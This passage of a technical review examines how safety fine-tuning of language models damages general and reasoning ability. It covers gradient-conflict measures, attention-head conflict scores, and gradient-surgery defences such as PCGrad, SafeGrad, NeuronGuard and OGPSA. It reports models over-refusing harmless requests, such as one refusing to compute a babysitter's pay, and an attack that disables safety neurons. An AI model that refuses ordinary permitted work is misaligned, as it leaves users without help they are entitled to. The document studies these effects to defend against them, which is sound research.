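The least similar safety data gave the lowest harmful share in all four comparisons, by 2 to 10 points. However, with 1,000 safety examples and Alpaca, the random selection did worse than the most similar one. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the task. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 random examples lowered the harmful share by 15 points after Alpaca and 12 after SAMSum, even though the later training included no safety data.

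The two recommendations concern different stages of training, so both can be right. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that when earlier safety data resembles a later task, the model uses the same internal pathways for both, and training on the task overwrites what it learned about refusal. Nothing in the later data counteracts this loss. Safety examples mixed into the task data do counteract it throughout training, and matching their format to the task's should focus their effect on the situations where the task would otherwise weaken refusal.

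"Similar" also has two meanings here. Rewriting deliberately changes a prompt's form, whereas cosine similarity between activations can reflect subject, length or style. A direct test would vary both the safety data used before fine-tuning (similar or dissimilar) and the safety data used during it (matched or unmatched). Hsiung and colleagues varied the earlier data but not the form of the 3% they added later.

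This result raises a possible concern for developers who spread safety data over many task types, because wider coverage makes it more likely that some of the data will resemble whatever a customer later trains on. But the tests used ordinary harmful requests, not other tasks such as summarizing harmful documents. Safety data that resembles summarization might hold up slightly worse in chat after a customer's summarization training and still be the only data that teaches refusal in summarization. The danger also shrinks if the customer's training includes safety data. Adding 3% safety data to SAMSum training reduced the gap between the most and least similar data from 3.3 points to 2.3, and brought the share of harmful responses below 5% in both cases.

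## Do safety and helpfulness gradients pull against each other?

In the most detailed measurements, which cover three open-weight models, safety and helpfulness gradients conflict in some components and agree in others. Their average agreement is close to zero, so across the whole model they look closer to unrelated than opposed. Safety training can still badly damage other abilities. In one of these models, it reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 87% to 21%. Opposing gradients probably explain only part of that loss, because the training data contained no mathematics and models trained this way sometimes stopped working through problems step by step.

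### How researchers measure conflict

The usual measure is the cosine similarity between the gradient of a safety loss, g_s, and that of a helpfulness (or utility) loss, g_u:

cos(g_s, g_u) = ⟨g_s, g_u⟩ / (‖g_s‖ ‖g_u‖)

Cosine similarity is the inner product from the first-order rule divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the gradients conflict. Dividing by the lengths makes values comparable across models and layers, but it also removes information about the size of each gradient, so a cosine of −0.5 matters little if one of the gradients is tiny.

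Some researchers compute the cosine at every training step. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests while fine-tuning it on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The cosine was negative in a large fraction of the steps, even though SST2 is harmless. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* found a consistently negative cosine, but a quarter of the user's data in that run was harmful, so the two objectives trained the model toward opposite answers to similar requests.

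*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared 400 examples of insecure code with 400 educational ones, using only the gradient of the final attention projection layer, which has over 26 million entries. It then subtracted the average similarity from each column, so a negative value means that two examples' gradients are less alike than average, and they may not conflict at all.

### Noise and high dimensions

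Each gradient is estimated from a small batch of examples, and noise in the estimates can make a strong conflict look negligible. Suppose the true gradients have length 1 and a cosine of −0.6, and the noise in each batch has nine times the squared length of the true gradient. Each measured gradient then has a squared length of about 10. If the noise is independent between batches, it cancels out of the inner product on average, leaving −0.6, so the measured cosine is about −0.6/10 = −0.06.

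Noise also makes the share of conflicting steps hard to interpret. Two unrelated gradients have a negative cosine about half the time, so a report of conflict in "a large fraction" of steps needs a baseline. *MorphAct* (2026), a paper on robot control, provides one by also comparing independent batches from the same task. It separately counts the task pairs whose cosine is still negative after averaging over 16 rounds. The safety papers would be easier to interpret if they did the same.

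Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles. If they have d entries, their cosine is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.0002 for 26 million entries. Real gradients vary along far fewer directions than they have entries, so chance similarities can be much larger. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) compared the gradient for a task inserted into pretraining with the gradient from unrelated text, using only the neurons that carry out the task. The cosine was 0.10 ± 0.09 in a model with 20 million parameters and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in one with a billion. Measurements in small models may therefore overstate interference in large ones. *PiKE* (2025) also found that data sources rarely conflicted in language model pretraining.

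Even a reliable negative cosine between gradients predicts harm poorly. *ForkMerge* (2023) found no strong correlation between gradient conflict and negative transfer, and negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting gradient pairs in every epoch and found that the count did not track performance. Neither study concerned safety, but both suggest checking any conflict score against how much ability the model actually loses.

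### Which safety examples produce the gradient

A safety gradient computed only from refusals may conflict with helpfulness more than one that also includes harmless requests. If the refusal gradient has an inner product of −a with the helpfulness gradient, and the gradient for harmless requests has an inner product of +b, an equal mixture of the two has an inner product of (b − a)/2. The conflict shrinks, and disappears if b ≥ a.

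Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, provide indirect evidence. They computed gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat for 1,200 harmful prompts, 1,200 plainly harmless ones and 1,200 harmless ones that sound risky. The gradients for refusing harmful prompts were similar and lay mostly along a few directions, so they reinforce each other when averaged. The gradients for helpful answers to plainly harmless prompts were more scattered and had little similarity to the refusal gradients. A batch containing only refusals should therefore produce a strong, consistent update, and adding harmless examples would weaken it. But the low similarity means the two sets of gradients are nearly unrelated rather than opposed. The study also measured each type of example separately, so a direct comparison of pure and mixed safety sets is still missing.

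Their analysis also shows how over-refusal can grow without any negative cosine. For a harmless prompt b, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. A small step along the average gradient for harmful prompts, ḡ, changes m by about

η(⟨g_refuse, ḡ⟩ − ⟨g_help, ḡ⟩)

where g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for training the model to refuse b and to answer it. Even if both inner products are positive, so that the helpful answer becomes more probable, the model moves toward refusing b whenever the left one is larger. In three models, a condition that guarantees this shift for small steps held for 70% to 84% of risky-sounding harmless prompts. It held about as often late in training as early on. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* also found that the similarity between toxic and merely toxic-looking prompts stayed high throughout ordinary safety fine-tuning.

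### Conflict in individual attention heads

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for conflict in attention heads, small components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. A model of the size they studied has roughly 800 to 1,000 heads. Their method, CAST, gives each head h a conflict score before safety training begins:

C(h) = O(h) · S(h)

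O(h) = (1 − cos(g_safe, g_util)) / 2

S(h) = exp(H_gen(h) − H_safe(h))

The gradient term, O(h), is 0 if the two gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. Cai and colleagues computed the safety gradient from 500 harmful prompts and no harmless ones, and the utility gradient from 500 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the sensitivity term, S(h), they switched off each head and recorded how much MMLU accuracy and refusal changed. H_gen and H_safe are the head's percentile ranks on these two changes. The score is therefore high for a head that has conflicting gradients and matters more for general ability than for refusal.

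The published averages of O(h) can be converted back into cosines. The table sorts each model's heads by O(h) alone and divides them into quarters.

| Model | Most opposed quarter | Next quarter | Next quarter | Most aligned quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.26 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.14 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.22 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

In each model, only one quarter of the heads shows clear conflict on average, and another quarter shows agreement at least as strong. The mean over all heads is slightly positive in all three models. The safety gradient came from pure refusals, so a mixed set might show even less conflict.

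### Training high-conflict and low-conflict heads

To test the score, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak. Half of the prompts were harmful and half harmless, and half of each type were written in the disguised style of a jailbreak. They used LoRA to train only the query weights, one of the sets of weights in each head. They sorted the heads by C(h) into four equal groups and trained one group at a time, so every group had the same number of trainable weights.

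The table gives averages over three random seeds. General ability is the average score on MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and two other tests. Safety is the average rate at which the model resists harmful prompts from three sets.

| Model | Heads trained | MMLU | GSM8K | General ability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 59.4% | 87.4% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| Llama | All | 46.3% | 20.8% | 36.8% | 90.6% |
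| Llama | Random quarter | 52.6% | 75.7% | 57.8% | 94.4% |
| Llama | Highest-conflict quarter | 48.5% | 68.8% | 56.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama | Lowest-conflict quarter | 55.7% | 77.2% | 61.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen | None | 68.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% | 57.3% |
| Qwen | All | 67.8% | 24.2% | 49.9% | 88.7% |
| Qwen | Random quarter | 67.4% | 71.4% | 70.5% | 78.6% |
| Qwen | Highest-conflict quarter | 65.7% | 36.2% | 54.8% | 77.3% |
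| Qwen | Lowest-conflict quarter | 68.3% | 83.8% | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| Mistral | None | 47.0% | 27.8% | 35.5% | 50.1% |
| Mistral | All | 38.5% | 11.6% | 26.1% | 73.0% |
| Mistral | Random quarter | 43.4% | 19.4% | 30.9% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | Highest-conflict quarter | 27.8% | 19.0% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Mistral | Lowest-conflict quarter | 47.6% | 18.8% | 32.5% | 65.1% |

In every model, training the lowest-conflict heads preserved 5 to 18 points more general ability than training the highest-conflict heads. In Llama and Qwen, it also gave slightly better safety.

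However, most of the improvement over training all heads came from training fewer of them. In Llama, training a random quarter of the heads instead of all of them raised general ability by 21 points, and choosing the lowest-conflict quarter added only 3.5 more. The corresponding gains were 21 and 3 points in Qwen, and 5 and 2 in Mistral. In Qwen and Mistral, training fewer heads also lowered safety by 7 to 10 points.

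Cai and colleagues conclude that a small group of high-conflict heads causes most of the damage, but their tests on larger groups don't fit this well. When they trained the 75% of Llama's heads with the highest conflict scores, GSM8K accuracy was 73.2%. With the 75% that had the lowest scores, it was 61.8%. Adding the remaining quarter lowered accuracy to 20.8% in both cases, even when that quarter had the lowest conflict. In Qwen, training either of the two middle groups left GSM8K accuracy at about 30%, which was worse than training the highest-conflict group. Yet training a random quarter, which would contain many heads from all three groups, left accuracy at 71.4%.

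### Correlation with the realized cost

Cai and colleagues also checked whether the score predicts how much general ability is lost per point of safety gained. The table gives the correlation between this ratio and three versions of the score across the four groups of heads. "MMLU cost" counts only the loss on MMLU.

| Model | Cost | Full score | Gradient term only | Sensitivity term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
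| Llama | General ability | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Llama | MMLU | 0.99 | −0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen | General ability | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Qwen | MMLU | 1.00 | 0.52 | −0.10 |
| Mistral | General ability | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | MMLU | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Each of these correlations rests on only four points, so it must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. The strongest results are for MMLU, which also supplied the calibration questions.

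The gradient term alone was a poor predictor of lost MMLU accuracy. Llama's heads were sorted into four groups by gradient conflict, and training each group gave MMLU scores of 53.6%, 55.5%, 55.1% and 53.1%, from most opposed to most aligned. Training the heads where the gradients agreed most therefore lowered MMLU accuracy as much as training those where they conflicted most.

The refusal part of the sensitivity term may also have had almost no effect. The sensitivity scores average about 2.4 in the top quarter of heads and 1.1 in the bottom quarter, which is what exp(H_gen) alone would give. Either H_safe was close to zero for most heads or the calculation left it out.

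Heads that look safe to train for one ability can be risky for another. Cai and colleagues repeated the diagnosis with 100 GSM8K problems instead of the MMLU questions. In Llama, the lowest-conflict group then had the worst general ability of the four groups (54.7%), and its GSM8K accuracy was 63.4%, against 83.4% for the next group. They suggest that switching off a single head rarely breaks a chain of reasoning, so the sensitivity term underestimates the importance of the heads that reasoning depends on. With 100 MMLU questions, the lowest-conflict group was again the best in both Llama and Qwen.

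### Forgetting and changes in answer style

Safety training may have worsened performance at mathematics without any conflict between refusing harmful requests and solving equations. WildJailbreak contains none of the worked solutions that GSM8K calls for, so nothing in the training reinforced writing them. The published examples of failure fit this explanation. A model trained on all heads gave only a wrong number, 66 instead of 81, when asked for the total number of frogs in two lakes. On another problem it gave the right number, again without any working. It also refused to calculate a babysitter's pay, which is over-refusal.

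The MMLU scores help separate these effects because each answer is only a letter, with no written reasoning required. Qwen lost less than one point on MMLU but 67 points on GSM8K, which suggests that it kept its knowledge but no longer applied it properly in longer answers. Llama and Mistral lost 13 and 8 points on MMLU, so a change in answer style cannot explain all of their losses.

Supervised fine-tuning can cause losses like these even without safety data. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on one subject at a time. Training on science lowered accuracy on logic puzzles from 31% to 10% and on mathematics from 82% to 75%. Training on mathematics, science, logic and code in turn left logic accuracy at 9%, but training on a mix of all four improved accuracy in every subject. This suggests that the subjects' gradients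 were not completely opposed.

A useful control for CAST would be to fine-tune on 10,000 harmless prompts in the same style. If GSM8K accuracy fell just as far, refusal could not be the cause. A second control would be to add worked mathematics problems to the safety mixture.

### Runs with PCGrad

Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with PCGrad, a form of gradient surgery that projects out the conflicting part of a gradient.

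| Model | Heads trained with PCGrad | GSM8K | General ability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | All | 71.0% | 59.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama | Random quarter | 78.4% | 60.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama | Highest-conflict quarter | 74.2% | 62.0% | 91.4% |
| Llama | Lowest-conflict quarter | 82.2% | 64.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen | All | 88.2% | 74.1% | 77.0% |
| Qwen | Random quarter | 36.2% | 57.7% | 74.6% |
| Qwen | Highest-conflict quarter | 39.4% | 55.7% | 77.3% |
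| Qwen | Lowest-conflict quarter | 84.4% | 74.2% | 80.4% |
| Mistral | All | 29.7% | 38.6% | 58.9% |
| Mistral | Random quarter | 20.4% | 35.8% | 65.9% |
| Mistral | Highest-conflict quarter | 17.2% | 34.9% | 68.6% |
| Mistral | Lowest-conflict quarter | 22.0% | 36.5% | 65.4% |

With all heads trained, PCGrad raised Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 20.8% to 71.0% with almost no loss of safety. In Qwen, it recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but safety was 12 points lower than with plain fine-tuning. When only a random quarter of Qwen's heads were trained, GSM8K accuracy was 36.2% with PCGrad and 71.4% without it, which is hard to explain if gradient conflict was the main problem.

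The comparison also favors PCGrad because its utility gradient came from the 500 MMLU questions used in the diagnosis, while plain fine-tuning had no such examples. Mistral's MMLU accuracy was 47.0% before safety training and 53.1% after PCGrad on all heads. Preventing damage would not by itself produce a gain like that, so the model probably learned from the questions themselves. Plain fine-tuning with the same 500 questions mixed in would show how much of the benefit came from the projection.

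### The cost to reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, so a change in answer style could reduce their accuracy even more. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on DirectRefusal, a safety dataset of 1,000 harmful requests, each followed by the same one-line thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal. The model's average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the model s1.1 was made from. With 1,000 examples from SafeChain, which contain long and varied chains of thought, accuracy fell only to 56.3%.

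Huang and colleagues then compared three reasoning models built from the same base model. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the harmful share is the proportion of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Safety data | GPQA accuracy | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |
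| DeepSeek-32B | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-32B | DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-32B | SafeChain | 54.6% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| LIMO-32B | DirectRefusal | 34.9% | 1.2% |
| LIMO-32B | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |

They conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But LIMO-32B lost 8 points after training on SafeChain and became no safer, so a gain in safety cannot explain that loss. DeepSeek-32B lost only one point, possibly because another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning in a similar style.

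In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller drop in reasoning scores in five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They also trained on 1,000 examples for five passes. They averaged safety scores over four tests and reasoning scores over five tests of mathematics, code and science.

| Model size | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
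| 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

On average, safety scores rose by 40 points and reasoning scores fell by 1.1. One of the reasoning tests has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the reasoning average by 0.7 points. The small changes in either direction may be noise.

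The STAR-1 examples cover eight categories of harm and come from 18 sources. For each request, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a chain of thought that applied a written safety policy, and GPT-4o filtered the outputs. The examples vary in harm and wording but not across task types such as translation or coding, so the STAR-1 result provides little evidence about spreading refusals over tasks.

The two studies also used different tests and different learning rates, with the rate in *Safety Tax* five times as high (5 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 10⁻⁵). STAR-1's reasoning came from the same model that had taught the five models to reason, so it would have resembled their earlier training data.

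The type of reasoning accounts for at least part of the gap. *Safety Tax* used the same number of examples and the same learning rate for DirectRefusal and SafeChain, yet s1.1-32B lost 31 points with DirectRefusal and only 7 with SafeChain. Longer reasoning isn't always better, though. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off.

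STAR-1's careful data selection seems to have mattered more for safety than for reasoning. When Wang and colleagues trained on 1,000 random SafeChain examples with their own settings, the 1.5B model lost 2.9 points of reasoning and the 7B model gained 0.2, compared with losses of 1.2 and 3.0 points with STAR-1. But the STAR-1 models scored 90% and 93% on safety, while the SafeChain models scored 66% and 67%.

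Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, and the performance loss may differ with reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on one reasoning subject preserved or improved performance on the others, and that the weight changes for different subjects were almost exactly at right angles, but their work included no safety training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback did reduce performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

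Harmless contrast examples may reduce both over-refusal and the loss of reasoning ability. Wang and colleagues added up to 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, each with a chain of thought and a helpful answer. In two models, the average share of borderline harmless requests answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, and the average reasoning score rose slightly, from 56.3% to 57.2%. The average safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

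## Does gradient surgery reduce the conflict?

Gradient surgery removes the conflict between the gradients it works on, but whether it beats ordinary training with well-chosen weights is much less clear. Several surgery methods from 2025 and 2026 produced safer or more capable models than their baselines. However, only one of the studies of them compares surgery directly with replay, using a single, rather poor replay mixture, and only one compares it with plain weighted training over a range of weights.

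### PCGrad step by step

Most of these methods descend from PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for networks that learn several tasks at once. (Cai and colleagues' mixed results came from the same method.) Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each task's loss separately.
2. Take the inner product of each gradient with every other task's gradient, in random order.
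3. If an inner product is negative, subtract the part of the gradient that opposes the other task. Otherwise, leave the gradient alone.
4. Add up the corrected gradients and take a step.

For two conflicting gradients, the correction to the first is

g₁′ = g₁ − (⟨g₁, g₂⟩ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

and the correction to the second is the mirror image. The new gradient g₁′ is at right angles to g₂, so by the first-order rule a small step along it leaves the second loss unchanged.

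In the earlier example, the helpfulness gradient was (1, 0) and the safety gradient was (−0.6, 0.8). PCGrad turns them into (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8). Their sum is (0.64, 1.28), which is 1.6 times the sum of the original gradients, (0.4, 0.8), so PCGrad makes the step longer but doesn't change its direction.

### PCGrad as a change of weights

Correcting g₁ adds a multiple of g₂, and correcting g₂ adds a multiple of g₁, so the result is always a new weighted sum of the two original gradients. Under conflict, the inner product is −|cos| ‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖, and collecting the terms gives

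g₁′ + g₂′ = (1 + |cos| ‖g₂‖/‖g₁‖) g₁ + (1 + |cos| ‖g₁‖/‖g₂‖) g₂

PCGrad scales up the shorter gradient more. With weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, the weighted gradients have lengths 0.9 and 0.1. PCGrad multiplies the helpfulness gradient by 1.07 and the safety gradient by 6.4, so the weights become 0.96 and 0.64, a 60/40 split. The safety loss then falls by 0.0064 instead of rising by 0.044.

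Some later methods correct only one of the two gradients. The table shows what each choice does in the example, starting from weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Gradient corrected | Effective weight on helpfulness | Effective weight on safety | Change in helpfulness loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.084 | +0.044 |
| Both (PCGrad) | 0.96 | 0.64 | −0.058 | −0.006 |
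| Helpfulness only | 0.90 | 0.64 | −0.052 | −0.010 |
| Safety only | 0.96 | 0.10 | −0.090 | +0.048 |

Correcting only the safety gradient makes the safety loss rise slightly more than applying no correction, because it removes the part of the safety gradient that opposed the helpfulness gradient.

Unlike fixed weights, PCGrad guarantees that neither loss rises, to first order, however small the safety weight, because its correction always raises safety to at least its break-even share. A developer who knew that share could get the same protection from ordinary weights, and fixed weights are arguably enough in practice. But the break-even share changes during training, and PCGrad recalculates it at every step.

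PCGrad's automatic boost can also amplify noise. The multiplier on the safety gradient grows without limit as that gradient shrinks. Once a model refuses most of its training prompts, much of the remaining gradient may be noise from the particular batch.

### Protecting refusal from a user's data

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) corrects only the gradient from the user's task. In its setting, a company fine-tunes a safe model on 1,000 examples supplied by a user, some of which are harmful requests with harmful answers. The company also has 100 trusted safety examples. At each training step, SafeGrad removes any part of the user's gradient that opposes the safety gradient, then adds the safety gradient with a weight ρ, normally 1.

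The table shows the share of harmful test prompts that got an unsafe answer after Gemma-3-4B was fine-tuned on film-review sentiment. The middle column shows the results when the company simply mixes the safety examples into the customer's data.

| Harmful share of customer's data | No defense | Safety examples mixed in | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
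| 15% | 53.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 54.1% | 32.7% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% |

Accuracy on the sentiment task stayed between 93% and 95% throughout. SafeGrad also did well on news classification and grade-school mathematics, and with the models Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. But with 5% harmful data, plain mixing worked just as well.

The advantage may not extend to harmless task data. Yi and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.02 between the user and safety gradients when the user's data was all harmless. It fell to −0.05 when 25% of the data was harmful and to −0.16 when all of it was. A developer who mixes refusals with ordinary translation or coding examples is closest to the first case, where there is almost no average conflict to remove.

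Besides the projection, SafeGrad differs from plain mixing in how much weight it gives safety and in its safety loss. Mixing 100 safety examples with 1,000 others makes safety about 9% of the training data. SafeGrad instead computes a separate safety gradient at every step and gives it the same weight as the user's gradient. Its safety loss penalizes the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the original model's next-token probabilities and the new model's, while plain mixing trains on written refusals.

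At 20% harmful data, the harmful-answer rate was 32.7% for mixing, 11.7% for a version of SafeGrad that trains on written refusals, and 4.4% for the full method. The new loss therefore accounts for the last 7 points of the reduction. The other 21 could come from the projection, the larger safety weight or both. Yi and colleagues varied that weight, ρ, from 0.5 to 100, but only with the projection switched on, so their results don't separate the two effects.

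The reweighting formula suggests that the projection may have contributed little. Correcting the user's gradient raises the safety weight from ρ to ρ + |cos| ‖g_user‖/‖g_safe‖. If ρ is 1, the gradients are equally long and their cosine is −0.05, the weight rises from 1 to 1.05. The increase would be much larger if the safety gradient were short, which is likely early in training because the KL loss and its gradient start at zero. Publishing the gradients' lengths alongside their cosines would show how much the projection changed the weights.

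### Choosing a gradient at random

NeuronGuard, the fine-tuning defense by Gao and colleagues, corrects only one of the two conflicting gradients, chosen at random. The rest of the method trains the model to refuse even when the neurons most associated with harmful prompts are switched off. Unlike SafeGrad, NeuronGuard has a published comparison with the projection removed. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the same sentiment task. NeuroStrike is an attack that disables safety-related neurons directly.

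| Gradient corrected | ASR, five jailbreak methods | ASR, NeuroStrike | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10–15% | 80% | 59% |
| Both | 6–17% | 22% | 66% |
| One at random | 0–1% | 4% | 92% |

This looks like strong evidence for surgery, but it is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. Averaged over many steps, correcting one gradient at random adds half as much weight as correcting both, so its results should fall between those of correcting neither and correcting both, yet it did far better than either. In the two-parameter example with equal weights, each loss falls by 0.040 per step with no correction, 0.052 on average with one random correction and 0.064 with both.

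The accuracy of 59% without projection is also suspiciously low for a task with only two possible answers. In the SafeGrad experiments, models kept about 94% accuracy on the same task after plain mixing. The low accuracy in NeuronGuard may come from an overly strong safety objective or unstable training. Gao and colleagues tried safety weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 and got accuracies between 89% and 93%, but all these runs used the random projection. Lowering the safety weight without projection would show whether surgery was needed.

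### Protecting general ability, compared with replay

The method from Sun and colleagues, called OGPSA, works in the other direction. It protects general ability during safety training by changing the safety gradient. It first computes gradients on small sets of general examples and turns them into perpendicular directions of length 1, written u₁, u₂ and so on. It then removes the safety gradient's component along each one:

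g̃_safe = g_safe − Σⱼ ⟨g_safe, uⱼ⟩ uⱼ

PCGrad changes gradients only when they conflict, but OGPSA removes the component of the safety gradient that affects general ability, even when that component would improve it. In the two-parameter example, with helpfulness as the protected ability, OGPSA changes the safety gradient to (0, 0.8). A step then leaves the helpfulness loss unchanged instead of raising it by 0.06, and lowers the safety loss by 0.064 instead of 0.1.

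OGPSA is close to replay with an adaptive weight. Replay adds general gradients to the safety gradient in a fixed proportion, whereas OGPSA adds or subtracts the amount needed to cancel the safety gradient's effect on the general losses.

Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with replay on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 10,000 safety examples with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. OGPSA used 200 helpfulness examples from UltraFeedback and 200 truthfulness examples from HaluEval as reference data, while replay added 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback. Each cell below gives the average of four safety scores, then the average of six general scores, both calculated from the published results. Before safety training, Qwen averaged 55.8 on safety and 56.9 on general scores, and Llama averaged 62.7 and 49.3.

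| Model | Safety training | Safety data only | With replay | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Supervised | 85.4 / 53.7 | 68.4 / 52.0 | 83.1 / 55.7 |
| Qwen | DPO | 72.6 / 55.3 | 60.9 / 56.0 | 78.9 / 56.5 |
| Qwen | Supervised, then DPO | 88.4 / 51.8 | 73.7 / 54.1 | 87.8 / 55.0 |
| Llama | Supervised | 79.8 / 47.0 | 65.2 / 46.5 | 80.1 / 48.7 |
| Llama | DPO | 72.9 / 40.4 | 56.5 / 50.0 | 73.8 / 49.2 |
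| Llama | Supervised, then DPO | 79.7 / 43.1 | 69.2 / 48.0 | 80.0 / 47.9 |

OGPSA raised general ability by 1 to 9 points over training on safety data alone, and safety never fell by more than about 2 points. Replay preserved general ability about as well in the Llama runs that included DPO, but it lowered safety by 10 to 17 points in every run.

This was a weak form of replay, however. Sun and colleagues tried only one ratio, with equal numbers of safety and general examples. Because refusals are short, adding the general data increased the tokens in supervised training from 4.0 million to 25.2 million, only 16% of which came from the safety data.

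The general data also seems to have done harm beyond diluting the safety data. After DPO with replay, Llama refused 63% of XSTest's harmful prompts, down from 88.5% before any safety training. In supervised training, replay left both models with less general ability than training on safety data alone. UltraFeedback may have been a poor choice of general data.

An ablation on Qwen partly controls for that choice. After supervised training, OGPSA with only 200 UltraFeedback examples as its reference scored 91.6 on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks, while replay from the same source scored 70.4. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, OGPSA scored 58.0 and replay scored 53.4. So the way OGPSA used the data mattered, at least compared with replaying this much of it. A fairer test would replay the same 400 reference examples, or a few hundred to a few thousand general examples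 in several proportions.

OGPSA's headline improvement is less impressive than it looks because most of it comes from one benchmark, a hard factual test called SimpleQA. Sun and colleagues report that OGPSA raised the average gain from 34.0% to 42.7% in Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% in Llama when supervised training came before DPO. They average the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, so a tiny change from a low starting score counts heavily. Llama's accuracy on SimpleQA was 0.3% without OGPSA and 3.3% with it. That difference adds 15.8 points to Llama's average, more than the entire improvement. In Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained.

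The safety scores also measure only how well a model resists harmful requests. None of the ten benchmarks measures over-refusal, so some of the preserved safety could be excessive caution.

### How long the protection lasts

OGPSA guarantees that a small enough step will not change the reference losses to first order. This guarantee does not cover abilities missing from the reference data, and it weakens as the parameters move, because the gradients change direction. Sun and colleagues therefore recompute the reference gradients every 30 steps in supervised training and every 5 in DPO.

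Most of OGPSA's benefit disappeared when its direction was computed once at the start and never updated. In supervised training of Qwen, accuracy on SimpleQA was 3.6% with regular updates, 1.0% without updates and 0.8% without OGPSA. The IFEval scores, in the same order, were 63.0, 58.0 and 57.3.

Protection also depended on the reference data. In DPO, helpfulness data better protected helpfulness and truthfulness data better protected factual accuracy, as the theory predicts. But when 200 mathematics problems replaced all the reference data in supervised training, accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 0.8% to 3.4% and the IFEval score rose from 57.3 to 60.6. Either the abilities share directions or the projection has some broader effect, such as weakening the update.

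The optimizer can also undo part of the correction. SafeGrad uses AdamW, which rescales the step after the projection, so the final update is no longer exactly at right angles to the protected gradient.

### Protecting what each layer computes

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the model's internal calculations instead of its losses. Their method, NSPO, relies on a property of linear layers. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and let the columns of K be the inputs it receives when the model processes general text. If safety training changes W by Δ and ΔK = 0, then

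(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer's output on that text stays exactly the same, however large the change. Updates with this property lie in what NSPO calls the null space of K.

In principle this is stronger than a first-order guarantee, but real text uses nearly every direction to some extent, so an exact null space would leave little or no room for learning. NSPO instead finds the directions that general text uses least and projects the safety gradient onto those. This makes the protection approximate, and a stricter cutoff for "least" preserves general ability better but makes safety worse. Computing K from a larger number of general examples had the same effect.

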